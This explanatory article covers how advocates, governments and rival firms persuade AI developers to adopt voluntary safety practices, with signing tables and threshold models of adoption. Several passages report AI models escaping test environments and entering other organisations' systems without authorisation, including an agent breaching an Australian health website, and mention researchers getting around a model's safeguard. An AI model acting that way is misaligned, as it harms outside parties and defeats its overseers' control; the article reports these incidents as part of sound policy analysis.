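# Persuading AI developers to adopt voluntary safety practices

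## What voluntary AI safety practices are and who promotes them

A voluntary AI safety practice is a safety measure that an AI company adopts even though no law requires it, such as letting outside specialists test a new model for dangerous abilities before selling access to it. These practices matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The dangers include models helping with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and models acting outside the limits their developers set.

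Laws in some places cover some AI safety practices and leave the rest to the companies. Rival companies, industry bodies, governments and advocates try to persuade developers to adopt measures that the developers are free to decline or later abandon. In 2018, after staff protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition among its reasons, as the policy writer Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

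### Five practices that recur

Most requests to developers are for some mix of a published safety policy, testing before release, outside audits, incident reporting, and slowing or pausing work.

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023 and compared the resulting policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical policy starts from a threat model, meaning a plausible way the developer's AI could lead to a catastrophe, such as a novice using the model to make a pathogen. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would make this possible, and tests whether the model is getting close. If it is, the developer commits to tightening security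 around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and adding safeguards on what users can get out of it. In many policies the developer also promises to stop if these protections are not ready.

The thresholds can be fairly specific. In December 2025, one threshold in Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" threshold, and during development for models that reach its "Critical" threshold.

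Writing such a document costs a company some staff time. The real expense sits in the promise to stop, because it commits the company to giving up sales at a moment it cannot foresee. The drafting reflects this. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, all twelve provided for their own revision, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no condition of that last sort. (In California the largest developers no longer have a choice about the document itself: the state's Senate Bill 53 requires them to write, publish and follow one.)

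Testing before release means trying to elicit the most harmful things a model can do before customers have it. The effort matters because a model that fails to explain how to make a nerve agent may lack the knowledge, which is reassuring, or may have been prompted badly, which is not. METR found that seven of the twelve policies state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. Testing takes time after a model is finished but before it has paying customers, when delay hurts the developer most. If the results are bad, the developer also has to build safeguards and test again.

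An outside audit means that the developer is no longer the only judge of its own work. The auditor may test the model or check whether the company's safety measures do what the company claims. The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies, calls for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, which leaves many choices about the audit to whoever hires the auditor.

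Researchers want deep, unrestricted access so that they can audit AI developers properly, while companies respond that too much openness exposes vulnerabilities or sensitive data. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* places this disagreement at the centre of the debate over the Paris Call, a declaration that governments and companies signed in November 2026. In the most intrusive form of audit, an outside assessor called an embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff.

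Incident reporting means telling governments, other developers or the public when a model has done something dangerous or nearly has. Some developers already do this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. A developer that reports incidents gives up some secrecy and may lose sales, because the reports worry customers and critics while a rival that doesn't report looks safer than it is.

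Slowing or pausing is the most expensive of the five, since the company gives up revenue and perhaps its lead. A company can halt a training run, a programme of tests or a release until its safeguards catch up. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported that the leaders of both companies pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short on safety. They were arguing for tighter rules at the time, so their remarks are better evidence that pauses happen than of why they happen. In the Paris Call, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. This is a weaker commitment than agreeing when to use those mechanisms.

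### Who does the asking

A rival company is the only persuader that can take on the same burden at the same time. This matters a lot to a conditional adopter, a company willing to adopt a practice if enough of its rivals do. In a matched pledge, one company commits first and a rival then publicly makes the same commitment. A rival can also apply pressure through comparison, because once it has let auditors in, journalists and customers can ask why its competitor has not. But its motives are open to obvious suspicion, since it benefits from whatever slows a competitor. Leaders who can point to a pause they have already taken have at least a partial answer to that suspicion.

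An industry body represents several competing companies. The type that matters most here is the self-regulatory body, which an industry founds or funds to set standards for its members and perhaps to check that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring one modelled on the US regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). People familiar with the plan told The Information that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026). Such a body can let members help write the standard and share the cost of developing it. It can also threaten to exclude companies, though exclusion hurts them only if customers, insurers or officials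 care who belongs.

Governments have more ways to promote voluntary practices. They can hold summits that give companies an occasion to act. Wildeford noted at the time that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all published safety frameworks around the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, and that Google DeepMind updated its own. Governments can also threaten binding rules if voluntary action falls short ("regulatory threat"). How credible this threat looks varies by government. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later Trump, who has resisted new safety rules, signed the accord with the six companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) included this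 summary of his terms: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Advocates, meaning research groups, campaigners and academics, cannot pass laws or share a competitor's costs, but they can supply expertise and ready-made text. METR, for example, originated the frontier safety policy. Some advocates also lend their names to agreements. The version of the Paris Call in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists four civil-society signatories, including SaferAI and LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio represented. Advocates can also threaten developers with publicity and political pressure. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Such a campaign targets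 governments, but a developer that fears the larger demand may find a smaller voluntary step more attractive.

All four can also use the threat of legal liability. Wildeford points out that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. As persuasion spreads a practice, a company that was asked to adopt it and declined can therefore become more exposed in a lawsuit after something goes wrong.

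### Agreeing to a practice and carrying it out

Uptake is a company's public agreement to a practice, whether by signing, joining or announcing. Implementation is what the company then does, as far as outsiders can check.

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments illustrate the difference between uptake and implementation. Sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish a frontier safety policy, and four more joined later, bringing uptake to twenty. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one, so at least eight of the twenty had not, though some may simply have been late. Publication is easy to check because anyone can look for the document on a website, but only somebody with access to the company can tell whether its staff ran the tests properly or would stop if they found a problem. Uptake with little or no implementation is called symbolic adoption.

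A gap between signing and implementation is normal in the first months, and the White House accord was at that stage at the end of 2026. The companies signed it on 29 September. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced deadlines for implementing it. Companies were to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. In a weaker commitment, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date. Until those dates pass, a signature is evidence that a company has joined the accord, but very little evidence that it is following it.

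Critics doubt that the second step follows unless someone insists on it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content of the Paris Call, but said such statements fail when no regulator follows them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

### The main requests so far

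- **July 2023, White House commitments:** the US government secures public safety pledges from leading AI companies.
- **May 2024, Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments:** sixteen companies agree to publish frontier safety policies.
- **2025, EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice:** signatories to a voluntary code alongside the EU's AI Act undertake to define tiers of systemic risk for their models.
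- **September 2026, White House accord:** six companies agree to internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and board oversight.
- **November 2026, Paris Call:** governments and AI companies commit to common evaluation, incident sharing and means of shutting models down.

The two most recent lists of signatories overlap only in part. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts. Google and Meta signed the accord but, as of BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, had not signed the Paris Call, a declaration still open to them. Published lists of the declaration's signatories also differ. The Canadian list has ten companies, including Sakana AI, while the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine and omits Sakana.

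Developers are not legally required to join either list. Signing can also require fairly little of them, because the wording is flexible. Under the Paris Call, for example, developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with their existing arrangements.

A company that intends to keep a voluntary commitment faces a harder choice. Wildeford describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each can gain by being the one who doesn't. If every developer follows strong safety practices, they all benefit from lower risk and greater public trust. Because the practices are voluntary, any developer can skip them, which lets it move faster, spend less and perhaps take the others' customers. The others know this before they sign.

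## Identifying and sorting the companies and people to persuade

A developer considering a demanding commitment looks at the rivals who could take its customers, so anyone who wants to spread a safety practice has to work out who those rivals are. Leaving a serious competitor off the list gives every company on it a reason to refuse, while including twenty minor ones fills the talks with companies that have very little to give up.

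### Which organisations to approach

The easiest way to draw up the list seems to be ranking developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A developer plans both figures before training starts, so a persuader can approach the developer before the dangerous model exists. Some laws use compute thresholds for the same reason.

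A list based on training compute can leave out efficient companies. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 that December. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth as many. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most of the benchmarks it tried. Both models are long out of date, but the calculation still works the same way. A fast follower, a company that reproduces others' advances soon afterwards and at lower cost, can be a serious competitor even if it uses relatively little training compute.

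Measured capability is closer to what people are worried about. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-backed body that would test frontier-class models from any country. According to TechCentral, he would include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and exempt start-ups and academic systems. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI would be covered once their models reached the frontier. Hassabis didn't explain how a US-backed body would get them to submit their models.

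The start-up exemption could also be large. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, describes research companies that prominent AI scientists have founded after leaving the big developers. Citing The Economist, Singh counts 29 of them in two years, with $23 billion raised between them. One, Safe Superintelligence, is young enough to be called a start-up, but its reported funding of $8 billion is enough to buy a lot of computers. A lab like this may also have no public model to measure.

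Whoever writes the capability test decides which companies are covered, and the self-regulatory body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would write its own. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to fall within the body's first round of assessments, though they could later if their models become capable enough. That scope would be much narrower than the one Hassabis proposed in July. It would spare the founders an early dispute with Meta but leave a large competitor outside the rules.

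Ranking companies by revenue identifies those that can afford safety staff and have a brand to protect. But fewer than 35% of the new labs in Singh's article had released a commercial product, so this ranking would miss most of them. It would also underrate developers that give their models away and overrate companies that earn most of their money from products other than AI, such as advertising.

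Market reach, the number of people who use a company's models, matters for harms that come through customers, such as fraud. An open-weight developer can't reliably count its users, because copies of its models run on other people's machines. Market reach is also a poor guide to accidents during development. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed involved models getting out of test environments, where the number of customers was irrelevant.

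It is probably best to start by choosing companies by how capable their models are, provided that somebody then adds by hand the well-funded labs with nothing on the market and the open-weight developers just below the frontier. The list should also depend on the practice. Testing before release concerns the companies about to release a model, while incident reporting concerns everyone who runs capable models with access to tools and networks, including those who run them privately.

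Some companies are worth persuading because they have power over developers. Cloud providers rent out the computers developers use to train and sell their models, and could require a safety practice in the contract. But Amazon and Microsoft also build their own models, so a customer may suspect that such a clause is meant to give them a competitive advantage. Even without a contract clause, a cloud company's actions can have large consequences for a developer. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got around a safeguard on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The US government then placed export controls on that model and another, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide for two weeks, according to TechCentral. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

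Chip makers have even more leverage over developers, but Nvidia has the least reason to use it, since developers who are racing each other buy more chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Nvidia has also invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence. Investors may be the only outsiders that a lab without customers needs to please, and they have the most influence before they invest. Insurers can charge a developer less if it submits to an audit. This could work for ordinary losses, such as a break-in at another company, but no insurer could cover the losses from a catastrophe, so premiums won't reflect the worst risks.

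### Who decides inside a developer

The right person to persuade depends on the request. A pause costs revenue, so in practice only the chief executive can agree to it. Research leads control the training schedule and know whether a proposed test would take two days or two months. Security staff run the monitoring that detects incidents. Policy staff negotiate the wording, including the phrases that let a company avoid its commitments. A persuader who talks only to policy staff may get a signed agreement that doesn't change the testing schedule.

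Six companies signed the White House accord. Five did so through the person who runs the company, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, signed for Google, but Hassabis was the person there who had pushed hardest for common standards. He spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials before he published his proposal. Anyone approaching Google needs Hassabis to work out what the company should do and Pichai to commit the company to it.

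Boards are harder to classify. The accord assigns an independent board committee to receive reports from internal and outside auditors and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. Many boards can enforce this by replacing the chief executive, but Meta's can't, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

If one person decides, the next thing to find out is whom that person listens to. In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a model of this, which sorts a company's stakeholders by three attributes:

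- **Power** is the ability to get the company to do something it otherwise wouldn't, through force, money or its reputation.
- **Legitimacy** means that people regard the stakeholder's claim as a proper one.
- **Urgency** means that the claim can't wait and matters a great deal to whoever makes it.

Managers give the most attention to stakeholders who have all three, less to those with two, and little to those with one. Managers' perceptions determine this ranking, so a stakeholder's position can change quickly.

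Suppose someone asks Meta to join a common system for reporting AI incidents. The ratings below are judgements about how things probably looked to Zuckerberg in late 2026, and the last column gives the model's name for each combination.

| Stakeholder | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Yes | Yes | Yes | Definitive |
| State attorneys general | Yes | Yes | Not on this issue | Dominant |
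| Senior AI researchers at Meta | Yes, they can leave | Yes | Rarely | Dominant |
| Safety research groups | Little | Yes | Yes | Dependent |
| Independent directors | Little | Yes | Not yet | Discretionary |
| Rival chief executives | Little | Doubtful | Yes | Demanding |

Meta's behaviour in September 2026 roughly fits the model. On 15 September Zuckerberg distanced himself from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for coordination, but two weeks later he signed the White House accord. The test is imperfect because the two requests differed. Amodei wanted companies to slow down together, while the accord is mostly about each company controlling and auditing itself, which Zuckerberg already favoured.

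The model is most useful to the groups low in the table, because they can use it to see what they lack. Safety researchers have an urgent claim that many people accept, but they can't make Meta do anything. Mitchell, Agle and Wood describe the residents of Prince William Sound as being in this position after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when they depended on courts and government to press their case. A research group that wants something from Meta should probably spend less time writing to Meta and more time with the state attorneys general.

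### Who signed, who declined and who was never asked

The table below shows where eleven developers stand on the five main requests. The columns for 2023 to 2025 follow the lists published by the White House, the British government and the European Commission. "Declined" means the company refused in public. "Unsigned" means it could have signed but had not, and is not known to have refused in public. "No known request" means the company is absent and no public evidence shows that anybody asked it.

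| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU Code 2025 | White House accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unsigned |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | No known request | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | No known request | Unsigned |
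| Meta | Signed | Signed | Declined | Signed | Unsigned |
| Nvidia | Signed (September) | Signed later | Unsigned | Signed | Unsigned |
| xAI | No known request | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed | Unsigned |
| Mistral | No known request | Signed | Signed | No known request | Signed |
| Zhipu AI | No known request | Signed | Unsigned | No known request | Unsigned |
| DeepSeek | No known request | No known request | Unsigned | No known request | Unsigned |

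Of the 55 cells, 33 are full signatures, one is a partial signature, and one is a refusal. In ten of the other twenty, the company could have signed but didn't, and in the remaining ten it may never have had the chance. Calling all of these companies hold-outs would be a mistake. Microsoft's absence from the accord, for example, doesn't show that it opposes outside audits, which it supported in Paris six weeks later.

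The Paris column is the hardest to interpret. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said he had brought together the heads of the largest AI labs. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Google and Meta only as companies that haven't signed, so either could have refused privately, wanted more time or received no real invitation. The US government's absence can't fully explain why they didn't sign, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed without it.

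Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has already signed an international safety commitment at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted.

### Why some companies resist

Three days after Amodei's proposal, Zuckerberg argued in a post on X that every lab has both the responsibility and the incentive to go only as fast as it safely can, and doesn't need anyone else's agreement to do so. He said customers will avoid models that don't follow their instructions, so a lab that neglects alignment (making a model behave as people intend) will fall behind. He added that a lab faces significant liability if its model causes harm. As an example, he said Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, without first asking its rivals to do the same, according to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

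Zuckerberg objects to making safety a joint decision, not to the practices themselves. According to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, he described independent evaluators as industry best practice and called for a larger and more varied supply of them. That objection fits with an essay from the month before, in which he wrote that the power of advanced AI should not end up with a handful of companies, institutions or governments. Meta's reasons for refusing the EU Code in 2025 were more legal. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

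The Muse delay is decent evidence that a company can slow down alone. The argument that AI labs have enough incentive to build safely is weaker. Customers punish a developer whose model harms them, but the owner of a website that a stray agent breaks into may not be a customer. Liability can also take a very long time. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* notes that Meta had just agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits by US states, which alleged that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement came many years after the products launched.

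Nvidia's Huang shares the view that regulation would make it harder for US companies to compete with Chinese ones, according to CNA. He and Zuckerberg may already have had some effect. In the account that 李 relays, the White House drafted an order to create a joint public and private regulator, but the plan stalled after both men publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says only that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The two accounts are compatible and come from the same anonymous sources. Huang objects to government rules, and he did sign the accord, which creates none.

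TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, released his latest model openly and argues that security comes from broad access, not technological barriers. He may not speak for the whole Chinese industry, but TechCentral describes open release as the general strategy of the country's leading labs. This affects which safety practices are worth requesting from them. Nobody can pause or recall a model once its weights are public, so a promise to shut it down is worth little, but testing it before release is worth just as much as it is for a closed model.

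### Sorting developers into groups

These reasons and the signing record suggest five groups. A company can belong to different groups for different practices, so calling Meta a hold-out is incomplete without naming the practice it has declined to adopt.

**First movers** act before they know what their rivals will do. Anthropic did this on outside evaluation in September 2026, when Amodei committed it to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access without waiting for other developers, according to his post in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A first mover bears the burden alone, and rivals suspect it of writing rules to suit itself. It already agrees with the practice, so asking it to publish the working details, such as the evaluators' contract and what they may disclose, is more useful than arguing for the practice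 itself. Rivals could then copy those details. The evaluators are well placed to make this request because they know which terms get in their way.

**Conditional adopters** want company. OpenAI looks like one on outside evaluators, since Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it would take a similar approach after Anthropic had moved. Musk and Hassabis also endorsed Amodei's essay, although Hassabis added that the details needed working through. Endorsements cost nothing, so xAI and Google belong here only provisionally. What these companies fear is that a rival will undercut them, and a suitable request is a commitment that takes effect once certain named rivals have made it too. (How many rivals it takes varies with the cost of the practice.)

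Competition law is also an obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei has asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law in the US, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules. If a company will adopt a practice only when its rivals do, a rival's chief executive can show it that the burden will be shared, but only an official like Ferguson can reassure its lawyers about the legal risk.

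**Selective signers** accept some texts but avoid others with similar commitments. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU Code and objected to the rest, particularly the copyright provisions. Since the obstacle is clear, the solution is to offer the safety part separately. Google signed everything except the Paris Call. Both the accord and the Paris Call provide for outside evaluation, so someone who wants Google to do more outside evaluation can work through the accord without getting Google to sign the Paris Call. The best messenger is whoever sponsored the text the company signed.

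**Hold-outs** were asked and said no. Meta is a hold-out on the EU Code and on coordinated slowing, but not on evaluators or, apparently, on incident disclosure. Its obstacle is having to decide jointly with others, so the request should be something Meta can do by itself and describe as its own policy. On evaluators, Zuckerberg told other labs that they "can just do this too," so a persuader can ask who Meta's evaluators are, what they can see and whether they may publish. Amodei would be a poor choice to ask these questions, and an auditor, a White House official or a large business customer would do better.

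**Companies that are willing but short of staff or money** sign commitments readily and then struggle to carry them out. Mistral may be one. It signed in Seoul, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* didn't include it among the twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025. Magic, a small start-up that builds coding models, had published one by then, so being small doesn't in itself prevent a company from doing so. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company lacks staff or interest. One way to find out is to offer a template, shared tests and a few borrowed specialists, so that a shortage of staff is no longer an excuse. A government safety institute could make that offer, with support from a peer company.

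Chinese developers don't fit any of the five groups very well, because so few requests to them are on the public record. They are hard to persuade partly because a US-run body would be asking them to hand models to a strategic competitor. Researchers they already work with, or a government outside the US-China rivalry, could more plausibly ask for testing before open release.

### Adopter categories and a dozen firms

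Campaign planners often sort people differently, by how early they adopt something new. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers called the first 2.5% of adopters innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority, and the last 16% laggards. The cut-offs come from a bell curve, on which innovators, for instance, adopt more than two standard deviations before the average date. This works reasonably well for large populations. A classic study in the field followed more than 250 Iowa farmers as they switched to hybrid seed corn.

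The adoption curve would divide twelve AI developers into 0.3 innovators, 1.6 early adopters, about four companies in each of the early and late majorities, and two laggards. The bigger problem is that the curve assumes developers decide separately, and they don't. Six companies signed the White House accord on the same day because the president had invited them to the same event, so the signing dates are little help in identifying which companies were keen.

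Companies' positions also change. Meta was among the first seven companies to sign the voluntary commitments in July 2023, but it refused to sign the EU Code two years later. xAI did not sign in 2023 and, according to TechCentral, is the only major frontier lab outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Yet Musk cautiously welcomed Hassabis's standards body within a day or so. Relying on a label such as "laggard" would have led to a wrong prediction about both companies.

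Other parts of Rogers's work hold up better when there are few companies. He found that people give great weight to the experience of others like themselves, and among a dozen firms, one respected peer is a large share of the population. He also listed features that help an innovation spread, including whether people can try it on a small scale and whether others can see the results. Companies can try incident reporting by starting with minor cases, but the results are hard for others to see, because a company that hides an incident looks the same as one that had none.

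### An example: shared incident reporting

Suppose an advocate wants developers to tell each other and one government, within a few days, whenever a model gets into a system without permission. The companies and governments that signed the Paris Call support part of this. According to the text the Dutch government published, they recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, but they promise only to explore whether a mechanism for doing so would help.

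The advocate should begin with the security leads at OpenAI and Anthropic, who have dealt with real incidents. OpenAI also has a recent failure to put right. One of its agents got into an Australian health department website on 18 June 2026, and the company didn't tell the government until September, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. The security leads can write a short form that says what counts as an incident, when the time limit for reporting begins and who gets the report. Google should help at this stage too, because the standards body it is planning with OpenAI and Anthropic would set rules for reporting incidents. If the three companies can't agree on what counts as an incident, there is no point in going further.

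The next people to persuade are the companies' lawyers, before any chief executive. A company that reports an incident provides evidence that could be used against it. Australia plans to make rapid notification mandatory, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't include limits on the use of reported information. A voluntary scheme lacks those limits too, so the advocate needs a government that will promise in writing how it will and won't use the reports. Britain is a reasonable candidate, since it appears on the Dutch list of signatories and has its own AI Security Institute. The advocate should also show the form to the FTC, because company lawyers will want the regulator to confirm that telling a rival about a break-in is very different from agreeing to slow down together.

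The form and the promise give the chief executives of the three companies something specific to approve. Microsoft and Amazon should come next because, as cloud providers, they may see an attack from the victim's side and can check whether reports are arriving.

Meta comes after them. It has already disclosed one incident, so the advocate need only ask it to use the same form and deadline next time, without joining any body. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the advocate can reach Meta, xAI and Nvidia at those meetings. An invitation through the Frontier Model Forum would not reach xAI. Mistral, Cohere and the other smaller Paris signatories mainly need a version of the form that one person can fill in, which the French government could reasonably send them.

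The advocate should approach Zhipu and DeepSeek before the Western companies finish everything. Otherwise, the Chinese companies will receive an American form that they had no part in writing. The advocate can ask their researchers to comment on the draft list of incident types, since commenting reveals no secrets and commits nobody. Each of these requests should be in writing, with a date and a named recipient, so that the advocate can later treat a company's failure to reply as an answer.

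## When adopting pays for a competitor

In theory the leading AI companies could slow down at any time. Competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and pushback from President Trump stop them, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). Most of the industry's proposals therefore depend on companies acting together. That is easy for safety practices where each company that joins reduces the burden of joining for the next, but with other practices, staying out becomes more tempting as more companies join.

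A small model of six equal firms, with illustrative numbers, helps to tell these situations apart. Each firm gains 2.5 points from adopting a practice, because customers trust the firm more and it has fewer accidents. Adopting also slows the firm somewhat, and the resulting loss may depend on k, the number of the other five firms that have adopted. A firm adopts if the gain is larger than the loss.

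The table shows the gain minus the cost, which is how much better off a firm is if it adopts than if it doesn't, given what its rivals are doing.

| Rivals that have adopted (k) | Fixed cost: 5 | Falling cost: 5 − k | Rising cost: 1 + k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | +1.5 |
| 1 | −2.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −2.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −2.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | −3.5 |

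### When the cost is fixed

If the cost is 5 whatever rivals do, nobody adopts. Winning over four companies does nothing to win over the fifth.

All six firms might still prefer universal adoption. Suppose each adopter also spares every other firm 1 point of damage, because an accident at one company makes the public suspicious of them all. If all six adopted, each would gain 5 points from its rivals' adoption and lose 2.5 from its own, leaving it 2.5 better off than if none had. But a firm gets the 5 points from its rivals whether or not it adopts, so they don't affect its decision. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the same term for a general slowdown.

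Protecting a model's weights against theft by a foreign government probably comes closest to this case. A company pays the same for security engineers, and access controls slow its research about as much, whether or not its rivals take the same precautions. Much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers.

A small fixed cost does not keep firms from adopting a practice. Writing a frontier safety policy might cost 1 point in this model, and all six firms would then adopt one without waiting for each other.

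Drug companies also profit from getting to market quickly, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make a drug company bear more of the consequences of the harm it causes. In the model, that would mean a larger private gain from adopting.

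### When each adopter makes it cheaper for the next

If the cost is 5 minus k, a firm adopts once three others have. The same firms with the same preferences can therefore remain at either zero or six adopters. A lone adopter would lose 2.5, so no firm wants to go first, but once six have adopted, none wants to stop.

The tipping point for the six firms is between three adopters and four. With four, each adopter has three adopting rivals and is half a point better off staying, while the two firms outside would each gain 1.5 points by joining. So the four stay and the other two join. With only three, each adopter would gain by leaving and each outsider would gain by joining, so the result depends on who moves first. A full group of six can therefore recover from losing two members, but if a third leaves, the rest may leave too.

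Some safety practices become more attractive to a company as its rivals adopt them. Testing before release is probably one, since a four-week test hurts a company less if its rivals also spend four weeks testing. Incident reporting may be an even better example, because silence looks suspicious once most companies report. Hiring outside evaluators should also get cheaper once there is a first contract to copy.

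If one of the six firms is reluctant, with a gain of only 0.5, it adopts only after all five others have. The others don't need it to adopt, because each already has four adopting rivals and is 1.5 points better off staying. A persuader facing one such firm can leave it until last.

If two firms are reluctant, adoption stops at four because each of the two waits for the other, although both would gain if they joined on the same day. If three are reluctant, the remaining three can't sustain adoption by themselves. Universal adoption would still be stable if the companies reached it, but they can't reach it by joining one at a time.

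The sociologist Granovetter (1978) worked out the general version in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. He imagined a square with 100 potential rioters whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows, although the two crowds are almost identical.

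Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

In the falling-cost case, a firm's threshold is 5 minus its gain, rounded up. If six firms each gain 2.5, they all have a threshold of three, so none of them starts. If one of them gains 5.5 instead, it will adopt alone, but the other five will still be waiting for two more. Adoption spreads to everyone only if two others also have higher gains of, say, 4.5 and 3.5. An enthusiastic first adopter can therefore achieve little if the next firm gains much less, and a persuader may do better to work on the second and third firms than on the first.

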